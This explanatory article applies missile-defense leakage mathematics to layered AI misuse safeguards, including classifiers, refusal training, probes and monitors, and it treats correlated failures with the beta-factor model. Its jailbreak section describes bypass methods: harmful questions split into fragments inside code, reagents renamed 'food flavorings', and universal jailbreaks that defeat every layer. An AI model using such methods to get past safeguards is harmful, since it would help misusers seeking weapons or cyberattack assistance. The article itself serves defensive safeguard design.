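# Layered AI safeguards against persistent attackers, analyzed with the mathematics of missile defense

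## What are layered AI safeguards, and why compare them with missile defense?

Layered AI safeguards are separate protections that a developer places around one AI model, so that if a harmful request gets past one, another may still stop it. Developers of the most capable language models, including Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT), use them mainly against misuse, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a fraud. No existing safeguard catches all misuse on its own. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, gives the usual reasoning that each mechanism alone is an imperfect defense, but together they make the model very difficult to misuse. Security engineers call this approach defense in depth.

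Missile defense analysts have worked on a similar problem for decades, since they also stack imperfect layers against an opponent who studies them. They have formulas for how much gets through and a list of conditions under which those formulas mislead. No published work appears to apply all of these methods to AI safeguards, so anyone who wants the comparison has to build it one method at a time, and some of the methods fit AI safeguards poorly.

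### One request, from prompt to ban

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, may read the prompt first and can block it before the main model starts to respond. Instead of refusing a blocked request, a developer can pass it to a less capable model, as Anthropic does when Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier triggers.

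An input classifier examines only the prompt, and attackers have learned to exploit that. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, describes attacks that split a harmful question into fragments, scattered them through a block of code, and had the model reassemble them.

The next layer is refusal training. The developer trains the main model to decline harmful requests, so this layer can use everything in the conversation. It is also the most exposed layer, because the attacker talks directly to the model that has to refuse. The developer can make refusals stricter for some users. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help to accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

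If the model starts to answer anyway, a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, can raise a flag. The probe multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model already computes those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a version for higher-risk uses that pauses the text on its way to the user. A second check then decides whether the content is harmful, and the answer either resumes or stops there.

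Other classifiers read the answer. An output classifier reads only the answer, and attackers got around one by telling the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it, which makes such a substitution much easier to spot. Anthropic's exchange classifier also checks the prompt alone before the answer begins, so it does the input classifier's job too. Because one classifier can do two jobs, counting the components in a developer's diagram is a poor way to count layers.

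Cascades make layers even harder to count. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same system, describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of probe and classifier. The first stage can flag a lot of innocent traffic because escalated exchanges aren't automatically refused. In one earlier version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. When working out what gets through, the two stages count as one layer, because both have to flag an exchange before the system blocks it. A harmful exchange therefore escapes if *either* stage misses it. The screen saves money, which the developer can spend on a better second stage, but it cannot add protection itself. OpenAI's main misuse monitor has the same structure. A fast classifier picks out conversations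 about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides which responses to block.

A monitor can also work after the fact, when the person asking about the virus already has the answer. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4, explains that offline monitors perform better than real-time filters because they can use more time and computing power, but they cannot intervene right away. They can also cover more than one conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries for activity that seems harmful only in aggregate.

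The remaining safeguard is action against the account. OpenAI lists several steps short of a ban, including extra monitoring, stricter blocking and loss of access to the most sensitive capabilities. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. These steps can't retract an answer already given, but they make the next request harder.

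### Jailbreaks and the people who look for them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to provide help its safeguards are meant to prevent. The code trick and the food flavorings are both examples. Most jailbreaks are narrow, meaning they unlock only one specific behavior. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which only unlock answers to requests it was blocking out of caution.

A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, though definitions vary slightly. Cunningham and colleagues require success on a majority of target questions in a specific domain, while the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests these systems, defines it as one that succeeds across a range of malicious requests. Under either definition, an expert may need a long time to find the jailbreak but can then reuse it for every later request.

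Reuse matters because most of the ways a model could contribute to a weapon appear to involve long processes and repeated interactions, according to Anthropic's consultations with biosecurity experts. Anthropic therefore does not design its strictest safeguards to stop someone from learning the chemical formula for sarin, a nerve agent, although they often do. At the current level of capability, OpenAI expects biological harm to come mainly from "persistent probing" for information with both peaceful and harmful uses.

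So the opponent to plan for is a persistent attacker, someone who keeps trying after failures, changes approach and can open new accounts. Anthropic's policy requires safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability.

### The multiplication argument

A defender has up to three chances to intercept a ballistic missile. In the boost phase, which lasts the first few minutes, the rocket motor is burning and the missile is bright and in one piece, but an interceptor has to start from close by to catch it. In midcourse, the warhead coasts through space for about twenty minutes on an intercontinental flight. The defender has more time, but lightweight decoys can coast beside the warhead because there is no air to slow them down. In the terminal phase, the atmosphere strips the light decoys away, but the defender has perhaps a minute left and can protect only a small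 area.

Building more than one of these layers helps because the fractions of targets that get through each layer multiply. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, gives the example of two layers that each destroy 97% of targets. The second layer faces only the 3% that survived the first and lets through 3% of those, so together the two layers destroy about 99.9%.

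The same sum works for a chatbot. Call the share of harmful attempts that a layer fails to stop its miss rate. Suppose refusal training misses 20% of attempts, a classifier misses 5%, and a monitor that can block responses misses 10%. (These figures are illustrative and describe no real product.) Of 1,000 harmful attempts, 200 get past the refusal training, 10 of those get past the classifier, and 1 gets past the monitor. The leakage, meaning the probability that an attempt gets past every layer, is

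0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Layering is appealing because the three layers in the example, none of them especially good, together match a single classifier that misses only one attempt in a thousand. The calculation includes only layers that can block an attempt. A monitor that reviews conversations the next day does not reduce the leakage of today's attempt, so its miss rate does not belong in the product.

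The calculation is also valid only if the layers fail independently. The classifier's 5% miss rate has to hold for the attempts that have already fooled the model, not just for attempts in general. Wilkening states this condition for the missile calculation and adds that there are few ways to test it under realistic wartime conditions. OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, with the stated aim of decorrelating them.

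Another assumption is that a layer has a fixed miss rate. Two results that OpenAI published for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make this hard to believe. The model responded safely to 94.3% of a set of severe biology prompts drawn from synthetic data, red-teaming (attacks that a developer commissions on its own system) and real use. It refused only 10.3% of a second set, which attacker models had written to jailbreak GPT models. The layer therefore missed about 6% of severe requests in the first set and about 90% in the second. The second set is deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that it does not represent ordinary traffic, but a persistent attacker does not send ordinary traffic either. GPT-6 Astra does far better on both sets, at 99.8% and 98.2%, and the gap between them nearly closes, at least for the attacks in that test. The 20% in the running example is a placeholder for a miss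 rate that depends on who is sending the requests.

Finally, 0.1% is the chance of success for someone who tries once and goes away.

### Where the comparison is loose

Wilkening's model is about missiles, and carrying it over to chatbots is an extension of it. The main correspondences are these.

| Missile defense | AI safeguards | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead | Harmful attempt | Loose: attempts are cheap, and the attacker can repeat them |
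| Interceptor layer | Safeguard | Close for layers that can block; loose for later monitoring and bans |
| Decoy | Harmless look-alike request | Loose: ordinary users send most of the look-alikes |
| Battle-space limit | Review capacity | Loose: a developer can pause an answer, but nobody can pause a warhead |

The comparison in the first row is probably the weakest. A country that launches a missile has one fewer left, while a person whose prompt fails can rewrite it and try again within a minute. Another difference helps the defender. A warhead that gets through keeps its full force, but a jailbreak elaborate enough to get through can make the model's answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this kind to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other. The difference between the two attacks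 worried them because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The comparison with decoys is closer than it looks in the table. In both fields the defender sets a threshold for what counts as a threat, and lowering it catches more real threats but also causes more false alarms. Wilkening notes that a defender with little information about enemy warheads may have to set the threshold quite low, and will then mistake many more decoys for warheads. Anthropic similarly set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block a band of requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this band a safety margin, and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. Checking one's own code for security flaws looks a lot like preparing an attack on it. Shooting at a decoy wastes one of the defender's interceptors, whereas blocking a programmer's honest question annoys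 a customer who had no part in any attack.

The battle-space limit is the number of targets and interceptors that a defense can track and guide at one time. Wilkening treats four shots per target as a reasonable ceiling. The closest AI equivalent is the capacity of the slower, more careful reviewers, both human and automated. That capacity is expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of computing power in some launches. Unlike a missile crew, a developer under load can hold a response until a check finishes or buy more computers.

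### Stopping everything, or stopping most of it

Whether 0.1% is a good result depends on what the defense is for. Wilkening distinguishes several possible aims, including blocking an attack completely and reducing it by some percentage. He chooses the first because the missile defense debate was largely about weapons of mass destruction. A system can meet a percentage target and still have a substantial chance of letting a warhead through. American planners at the time wanted 95% confidence of destroying 95% of an incoming attack. Wilkening calculates that, for an attack of 20 warheads, this standard gives roughly a two-in-three chance that none gets through.

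AI developers face both kinds of problem. With fraud and spam, the harm rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If fraudsters made a million attempts a month against the system in the running example, about 1,000 would succeed. Those 1,000 would harm their victims, but they are a tiny fraction of the attempts that would succeed without the safeguards. A system that let through twenty times as many would still be well worth having.

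Now suppose that 1,000 attempts come from people seeking help with a weapon that could kill thousands. At the same 0.1% success rate, one attempt would succeed on average. If it gives someone the help they still needed to build the weapon, thousands could die even though the safeguards blocked the other 999 attempts.

Safeguards usually aim to prevent a completed harmful project, and a single leaked answer seldom completes one. OpenAI says it is less concerned about one response slipping past one layer, because it hypothesizes that a biological attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If so, the attacker has to get past the safeguards many times, which helps the defender a great deal until the attacker finds a universal jailbreak. This argument is weaker in cybersecurity, where one of OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios is a self-spreading exploit against a widely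 used system, because an attacker needs only one such exploit.

Anthropic's choices roughly follow this division. The real-time classifiers it launched with Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. When it suspects spam, it may simply add instructions that steer the model's response. According to its later post on Fable 5, its cybersecurity classifiers do not cover ordinary fraud and scams.

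## How do analysts calculate what gets through a missile defense?

Wilkening's stricter goal is a defense that lets nothing through, and calculating the odds of that takes only a few lines of algebra. He starts with one warhead, extends the calculation to a whole attack, and then adds layers of defense. Most disagreements about missile defense are over the numbers people put into the formulas.

### From one warhead to a whole attack

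Let K be the probability that the defense destroys a given warhead, and let W be the number of warheads in the attack. If every warhead faces the same K, and the fate of one has no bearing on the fate of the next, the probability that none gets through is K multiplied by itself W times:

P(no leaks) = K^W

Under this formula, a defense that destroys 97% of warheads has a 74% chance of stopping all 10 in a small attack, but only a 5% chance of stopping all 100 in a large one. A planner who can accept some warheads getting through can use the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of any given number doing so. In the attack of 10, there is a 23% chance that exactly one warhead gets through and a 3% chance that two or more do.

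To defend the United States against a small attack, Wilkening asks for a 0.8 probability that nothing gets through. To defend allied cities against shorter-range missiles, he asks for only 0.5, but this is still a demanding standard because it covers the opponent's entire arsenal over a whole war. To meet it against 100 missiles, the defense would have to destroy each one with a probability of about 0.993.

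### Why extra interceptors stop helping

K has two parts, and the first covers failures that affect every interceptor at once. The radar may never detect the warhead. A computer may classify it as a decoy, so nobody shoots at it. The command system may fail to pass the tracking data to the interceptors. Each of these is a common-mode failure, a single cause that defeats every shot at that warhead. Wilkening accounts for these failures with P(track), the product of three probabilities: that the sensors detect the warhead and track it precisely enough, that the system classifies it as a warhead, and that the shared equipment works.

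The second part covers the shots themselves. Call the chance that one interceptor destroys its target the single-shot kill probability, k. The interceptor misses with probability 1 − k, and n interceptors all miss with probability (1 − k)^n. The chance that at least one hits is whatever remains, so

K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)^n]

Designers in the late 1990s hoped for a k of about 0.80 to 0.85. At 0.8, one interceptor misses 20% of the time, two both miss 4%, and four all miss 0.16%. With a k of 0.8, Wilkening's formulas give the following chances of stopping every warhead in an attack of 10.

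| P(track) | 1 shot per warhead | 2 shots | 4 shots | Unlimited shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6% | 40% | 59% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 60% | 89% | 90% |
| 1 (perfect) | 11% | 66% | 98% | 100% |

The second shot helps a lot in every row, but shots after the fourth add almost nothing. With a P(track) of 0.95, no number of interceptors gets the defense past 60%.

P(track) sets an upper limit on K, because with unlimited shots the bracket in the formula becomes 1 and K equals P(track). To stop all 10 warheads with probability 0.8, P(track) to the tenth power must be at least 0.8, so P(track) must be at least 0.978. If detection, classification and the shared equipment each worked 99% of the time, P(track) would be only 0.970, and the defense would fall short of the 0.8 goal however many interceptors it fired. Once P(track) is above about 0.985, the interceptors can be fairly ordinary. Wilkening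 finds that a k of about 0.70 is enough with four shots per warhead, or 0.92 with two.

The formula assumes that the shots are independent or that k already accounts for earlier misses. Wilkening says the shots might not be independent, because a near miss can knock the warhead off course or change how it looks to the next interceptor, and an interceptor arriving late can misidentify an earlier one as the target.

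A second independence assumption, between warheads, is easier to overlook. The 0.978 holds if the tracking system loses each warhead separately. If one broken radar instead loses all 10 at once, a P(track) of 0.95 means up to a 95% chance of stopping every warhead and a 5% chance of stopping none. An average of half a warhead slips past the radar in both cases, but in the second case planners have to prepare for all 10 getting through together.

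### An official claim, worked backward

Officials rarely publish k or P(track), but they sometimes give an overall figure. In December 2010 General Patrick O'Reilly, then head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told a congressional committee that the chance of intercepting one intercontinental missile from Iran was "well in the high 90s". He said this chance would start to fall only if an enemy launched more than seven missiles at once.

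*Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a blog analysis from Mostly Missile Defense, calculates the k implied by this very confident statement to Congress. The United States had 30 interceptors in service, enough to fire four at each of seven missiles but not at each of eight, so the claim presumably rests on four shots per target. If the shots are independent, an overall figure of 97.5% needs a k of only about 60%, meaning each interceptor could fail two times in five.

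Stopping all seven missiles requires a higher k. For the same 97.5% chance of success, k must be about 75%, and interceptors with a k of 60% would stop all seven only about 83% of the time. At the time of the analysis, interceptors of the type in service had been tested only five times, with a success rate of 40% to 60% depending on whether one counts destroyed warheads or "successful intercepts".

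All of these figures assume that no single fault can defeat all four interceptors. Mostly Missile Defense points out that a significant chance of such a fault would limit the system's success rate, however many interceptors it fired. O'Reilly's claim therefore requires P(track) to be above 0.97 and k to be reasonably high.

### What a second layer adds

If each layer has its own interceptors and its own sensors, the leakages multiply, as they did in the chatbot example. For m layers with leakages L1 to Lm,

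K = 1 − L1 × L2 × … × Lm

Wilkening's two 97% layers together have a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead. By the no-leak formula, that gives them about a 90% chance of stopping all 100 warheads, compared with 5% for one layer alone.

Some of that improvement comes from firing more interceptors. 38 North's *Layered Defenses and Interceptor Efficiency*, an analysis of missile defense for South Korea, calculates the k needed when each layer fires two interceptors at every warhead. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 50 missiles, one layer needs a k of 0.954, while two layers need 0.786. American designers have historically aimed for 0.8 to 0.9, so the first requirement is unrealistic and the second is plausible. But the two-layer defense also fires four interceptors at each warhead instead of two. The calculation doesn't include P(track), so a single layer firing four would get the same result.

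Putting P(track) back into the calculation shows the value of a separate layer. A single layer with a P(track) of 0.95 that fires four shots per warhead, each with a k of 0.8, has a leakage of 5.2%. Two layers that split those four shots evenly, each with its own radar and a P(track) of 0.95, each leak 8.8% of the warheads that reach them, and together they leak 0.8%. If both layers share one radar, they lose track of the same warheads, and the leakage returns to 5.2%. The whole gain therefore came from the second radar. Similarly, two AI classifiers trained on the same examples might miss the same attacks, like two launchers that depend on one radar.

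Wilkening gives an example of how rare common-mode failures between layers must be for the multiplication to hold. A defense with two equal layers, each firing up to four interceptors per warhead, must have a 50% chance of stopping all of 100 warheads. The hardware can be rather mediocre, with a k of about 0.60 and a P(track) of about 0.94 in each layer, but failures common to both layers must stay below roughly 0.1%.

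The reason is that each of the 100 warheads has a chance of getting through because of the shared failure. If that chance is 0.1% per warhead, the probability of a perfect defense falls from 50% to 45%. If it is 1%, the probability falls to 18%.

Flight testing could not establish a figure like 0.1%, because an event that rare would occur on average once in 1,000 tests. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, the United States has run 20 intercept tests of its main homeland system in 25 years, at $200 million to $300 million each. A planner who uses 0.1% is relying on engineering judgment about which parts the two layers share.

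### Patriot in 1991, and what counts as a hit

In combat, k has sometimes been much lower than designers hoped. The United States built the Patriot system to shoot down aircraft, then rushed it into service against Iraq's modified Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Shortly after the war, officials claimed it had intercepted 96% of them. Critics challenged this, and the Army cut its figures to 40% for missiles fired at Israel and 70% for those fired at Saudi Arabia.

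The revised figures counted an intercept as successful if it destroyed the warhead, damaged it, or pushed it far enough off course to spare the target. The Army claimed high confidence in only 25% of cases that the warhead had been destroyed. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the evidence supported a rate of 9%, and possibly less. Wilkening takes a single-shot kill probability of 0.09 to 0.25, "and possibly lower", from these assessments. Four independent shots per warhead would stop 31% to 68% of warheads at those probabilities, compared with 99.8% at a probability of 0.8.

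Iraq's missiles were so badly made that they broke up and swerved on the way down, which scattered fragments around the warhead and made it hard to hit. This was unintentional. The engineers had not thought to test for it, and anyone estimating a miss rate can be surprised in the same way.

A later case is harder to interpret. In November 2017 Houthi forces in Yemen fired a missile at Riyadh airport. According to evidence cited by the American Physical Society, a Patriot battery launched five interceptors at it and all five missed. If each had a k of 0.8 and the shots were independent, that would happen about once in 3,000 engagements. It would be unsurprising if k were 0.25, or if one fault had caused every miss. A single engagement, remembered because it went wrong, can't show which explanation is right, but it does make it seem doubtful that this battery had both a high k and independent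 shots against this missile.

### Recent wars, and the choice of denominator

On April 13, 2024, Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, along with drones and cruise missiles. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own, leaving about 60 for the defense. About 10 hit their targets, and perhaps another 10 landed too far from their targets to count as hits. From these estimates, the American Physical Society puts the interception rate of the combined Israeli and American defenses at 60% to 80%.

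Of all 120 missiles launched, 92% failed to hit their targets, but using that figure to judge the defense gives it credit for Iran's faulty missiles. The defenders also had advance warning from Iran. The success rate of Israel's Iron Dome, which handles much shorter-range rockets, also depends on which rockets are counted. It reportedly stops 80% to 90% of the rockets it engages, but only about 40% to 45% of those launched at the area it defends.

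Analysts can't calculate leakage from an interception count unless they also know how many weapons the attacker fired, and some published counts omit that number. Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026), for example, reports a count from the top official of the Gulf Cooperation Council, an alliance of Arab states, without the number that Iran fired.

Ukraine provides the most detailed recent interception rates, which range from 8% to 90%. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that the rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% the following March. *Украинская ПВО перехватила 90% дронов, но только 17% баллистических ракет*, a report from the Ukrainian news outlet Ракурс, gives NATO's data for May. *Міноборони*, from Радіо Свобода, Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, gives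 the Ukrainian defense ministry's figures for June. The lowest rate comes from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*.

| Period in 2026 | Share intercepted | What the figure counts | Who counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90% | All aerial targets | Ukrainian figures | Kossov |
| May | 90% and 17% | Drones and ballistic missiles, separately | NATO | Ракурс |
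| June | 89% and 40% | All aerial targets, and ballistic missiles alone | Ukraine's defense ministry | Радіо Свобода |
| September to November | 8% | Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | Air force for interceptions, independent researchers for launches | The New Voice of Ukraine |

The overall interception rates mostly reflect how many drones were shot down. In May, NATO counted about 8,150 drones and 211 missiles of all kinds. With 90% of the drones shot down, the combined rate would have been about 88% if every missile had got through and about 90% if none had. A reader could not tell from the combined rate whether the missile defense was useless or perfect. Similarly, a chatbot's average refusal rate hides how often it refuses the harder requests when easy ones make up most of the test.

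The 8% figure has a different weakness because its denominator is an estimate. Ukraine's air force reported 26 interceptions but did not disclose how many missiles Russia had fired. Frontline Data Lab, a research group that works from public sources, estimated the total at 331.

Even if the estimate is right, 8% is not a single-shot kill probability, because many missiles meet no interceptor. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) explains that Patriot is the only system in Ukrainian service that can stop Russia's main ballistic missile, and that Ukraine has too few batteries and interceptors to cover every city. In Wilkening's formula, n is zero for a missile that meets no interceptor, so K is zero however good the hardware is.

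By a rough calculation, the shortage alone could have limited Ukraine to stopping about 10% of the missiles, even if its interceptors never missed. The estimate of 331 launches in 83 days comes to about 120 a month, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said the country was receiving 12 Patriot interceptors a month. The calculation assumes that Ukraine relied on those deliveries alone and fired one interceptor at each missile. We therefore can't tell from the 8% figure whether the interceptors Ukraine did fire worked well or badly.

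### The American test record

Testers at least know how many interceptors they fired. The main American system against intercontinental missiles is Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle, a device that steers itself into the warhead and destroys it by impact. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists 12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts since 1999. The American Physical Society, whose list extends to a later date, counts 11 destroyed targets in 20 tests.

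The two tallies are inconsistent. The agency reported another success in December 2023, which would bring its own count to 13 of 20. The difference between an intercept and a destroyed warhead may explain part of the gap.

Either way, the sample is small. For 12 successes in 19, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 38% to 84%. The chance that four independent shots all miss is the single-shot miss rate raised to the fourth power, so uncertainty about the interceptor produces much greater uncertainty about the defense. That chance is about 15% at the bottom of the interval and less than 0.1% at the top.

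The agency also lists the causes of the failures, which matter as much as the total number. In 2000, 2002 and 2013 the kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster. One kill vehicle had a cooling fault in its infrared sensor, and another made a guidance error in the last seconds. Two interceptors did not launch, one because of a software configuration and the other because a support arm in the silo did not retract.

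Some of these look like faults that the next interceptor would probably not repeat, but a bad software configuration could disable every interceptor that has it. Tests that fire one interceptor at one target can't show how often interceptors fail together. The agency has fired two interceptors at one target only once, in March 2019. Wasserbly reports in *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* that the second interceptor launched about 50 seconds after the first and that the test succeeded.

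The agency prefers a broader figure, 92 successes in 112 attempts since 2001, or 82%. This figure combines the midcourse system with Patriot, the ship-based Aegis system and THAAD, which defends smaller areas against shorter-range missiles. *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (Grego, 2014) objected to an earlier version of this total, in which only 17 of 81 attempts involved the midcourse system. Good results against short-range missiles are evidence about the systems tested, but they don't show how well a defense works against intercontinental missiles.

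Test conditions have also favored a high P(track). The American Physical Society notes that in every successful midcourse intercept, the testers chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. Only two tests used targets of intercontinental range, and none involved several attacking missiles. A success under these conditions is evidence about k, given that the defense has found the right object, but much less evidence about whether the defense would find it.

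### The defenders' reply

The Missile Defense Agency says its tests give it confidence in the system's basic design and effectiveness. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the agency rejected the conclusions of the physicists' study when the first edition appeared.

There is some good evidence for better engineering. THAAD has hit its target in all 16 attempts since 2006, using interceptors in their operational configuration. A system with a true success rate of 83% would have only about a 5% chance of hitting 16 times in a row, so THAAD's rate under test conditions is probably higher than 83%. The December 2023 success, described in the Missile Defense Agency's *FTG-12 (Flight Test Ground-Based Midcourse Defense-12)* (2023), used an upgraded midcourse interceptor against an intermediate-range missile. A replacement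 interceptor is due from 2028.

The agency is also working on P(track). The defense publication Janes reports that a new long-range radar in Alaska has tracked its first live target resembling an intercontinental missile and sent the data to the command system. Wilkening thought in 1999 that the United States might keep ahead of less advanced opponents if it steadily improved its defenses and had its own "red teams" try to beat them.

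The Pentagon's independent testing office concluded that the midcourse system, with its full set of sensors and command equipment, has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society quotes this finding and accepts that the system may offer some defense against the simplest threats. It also agrees that careful engineering of the new interceptor should fix some of the old reliability problems.

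The remaining disagreement is mainly about P(track) against an opponent who is trying to lower it. Better boosters and kill vehicles raise k, and the test record gives reasonable grounds to believe that k has risen in some systems. A better radar may raise P(track), but tests against cooperative targets do not show by how much. To find out, testers would have to launch realistic countermeasures without telling the defense when. As of 2021, no midcourse flight test had included complex countermeasures.

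## How much protection is lost when layers share a weakness?

In the missile formula, a shared failure defeats every interceptor at once, so the defense's chance of success cannot exceed P(track). AI safeguards can also share a weakness only partially, as when two classifiers miss many of the same attempts but still catch some of each other's misses. The calculation needs a number for how much their misses overlap.

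### The formula for two layers

That number is the correlation of misses, written φ (the Greek letter phi). It is zero when a miss by one layer is no help in predicting a miss by the other. It is positive when the layers tend to miss the same attempts, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. If the two miss rates are p1 and p2, then

share that both miss = p1 × p2 + φ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

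*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to jailbreak defenses. The first term is the multiplication from the chatbot example, and the second corrects it for overlap. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation, but it requires both layers to evaluate the same input. It no longer applies if one layer rewrites the prompt before the next layer receives it.

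For two layers that each miss 10% of attempts, the product is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, so the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09φ.

| φ | Both layers miss | Chance that the second layer misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The first layer alone leaks 10%. An independent second layer removes 9 of those 10 percentage points, while one with a φ of 0.3 removes 6.3. For layers with equal miss rates, φ is the fraction of the second layer's benefit lost to the overlap, so the benefit disappears only when φ is 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the more general point that adding a layer reduces leakage whenever it blocks anything the existing layer lets through.

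With one layer alone, 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The developer calculated that layering would reduce this to 10, but because the layers share a weakness, 37 succeed. Losing 30% of the expected reduction is tolerable for fraud. For requests for help with a weapon, it matters more that 3.7 times as many attempts succeed as the developer calculated.

Assuming independence causes a larger relative error when the layers are better. With a φ of only 0.1, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 1.9% instead of 1%. Two layers that each miss 1% let through 0.11% instead of 0.01%, about eleven times the rate predicted under independence. This happens because the product of the miss rates falls with the square of the miss rate, while the correction for correlation falls only roughly in proportion to it. A developer with two excellent layers therefore needs them to be much closer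 to independent before it can safely multiply their miss rates.

When the miss rates differ, φ cannot reach 1. Take the refusal training and the classifier from the running example, which miss 20% and 5% of attempts. They overlap most when the refusal training also misses every attempt that the classifier misses. Even then, the classifier catches the other 15% that the refusal training let through, so the two layers disagree on those attempts and their correlation is imperfect. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the maximum, where p1 is the smaller miss rate:

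maximum φ = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

If the classifier misses 5% of attacks and refusal training misses 20%, φ can be at most 0.46. At that value, the pair misses 5%, the same as the classifier alone, so refusal training adds no protection. For two layers that each miss 10%, a φ of 0.46 would preserve more than half of the second layer's benefit. Comparing φ between pairs of layers can therefore mislead unless their miss rates are similar.

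### One trick that beats all three layers

For three layers, a developer also needs to know how often all three fail together, which correlations between pairs don't determine. The simplest assumption is that some attempts share a feature that defeats every layer.

Suppose that 1% of attempts against the running example use a trick that beats the refusal training, the classifier and the monitor alike. Each layer's overall miss rate stays at 20%, 5% or 10%. (These figures are still illustrative.) Of 100,000 attempts, the 1,000 that use the trick all get through. The refusal training misses 20,000 attempts in total, so it must miss 19,000 of the other 99,000, or 19.19%. By the same subtraction, the classifier misses 4.04% of the others and the monitor misses 9.09%. If the layers fail independently on those other attempts, the leakage is

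0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1919 × 0.0404 × 0.0909 = 0.0107, or 1.07%.

Leakage was 0.1% without the trick. With it, leakage is more than ten times higher, although testing any one layer would give the same result as before. Roughly 1,070 attempts succeed, and 1,000 of them use the trick.

The developer might respond by adding a fourth layer that also misses 10% of attempts. If it has the same weakness, it stops about 63 of the 70 successful attempts that don't use the trick and none of the 1,000 that do:

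0.01 + 0.0007 × 0.0909 = 0.0101, or 1.01%.

Multiplying the miss rates would have predicted a tenfold cut in leakage. The developer could still get that cut from a fourth layer with the same 10% miss rate, provided that the trick works no better against it than other attempts do. That layer would block nine in ten of the remaining attempts, including those that use the trick, and reduce leakage to about 0.11%.

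Testing the layers in pairs could easily miss the problem. In this example, the leakage is almost eleven times what independence predicts, but φ is only 0.06 to 0.13 for each pair among the original three layers. A developer might reasonably read those values as close to independence.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup pumps and generators, and they call it common cause failure. Their simplest model uses the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes shared with the rest of its group. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 manual that Pickard, Lowe and Garrick prepared for American nuclear regulators and the power industry, describes the model. If a component fails with probability Q, the whole group fails together with probability βQ, and the component fails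 on its own with probability (1 − β)Q.

Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 10%. A shared cause then disables both pumps once in 10,000 demands, while independent failures would disable both only about once in a million. Even a small β can account for nearly all the failures of a redundant system.

The model fits AI safeguards imperfectly because it assumes the components are alike. In the running example, the trick accounts for 5% of the refusal training's misses, 10% of the monitor's and 20% of the classifier's, so no single β describes the stack.

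The beta factor model also assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group, but plant records show that this isn't always true. According to Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, the model is reasonably accurate for up to three or four components and too pessimistic for larger groups. Engineers use models with more parameters when they need to count causes that disable only some components. The calculation with the trick has the same bias, since a real jailbreak might beat three layers and fail against the fourth.

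The manual separates a common cause into a root cause and a coupling mechanism, the route by which that cause reaches several components. For example, moisture on an upper floor can travel through unsealed conduits and disable equipment on the floor below. One faulty maintenance procedure can also disable pumps in separate rooms, a connection an engineer would miss by checking only where the pumps are.

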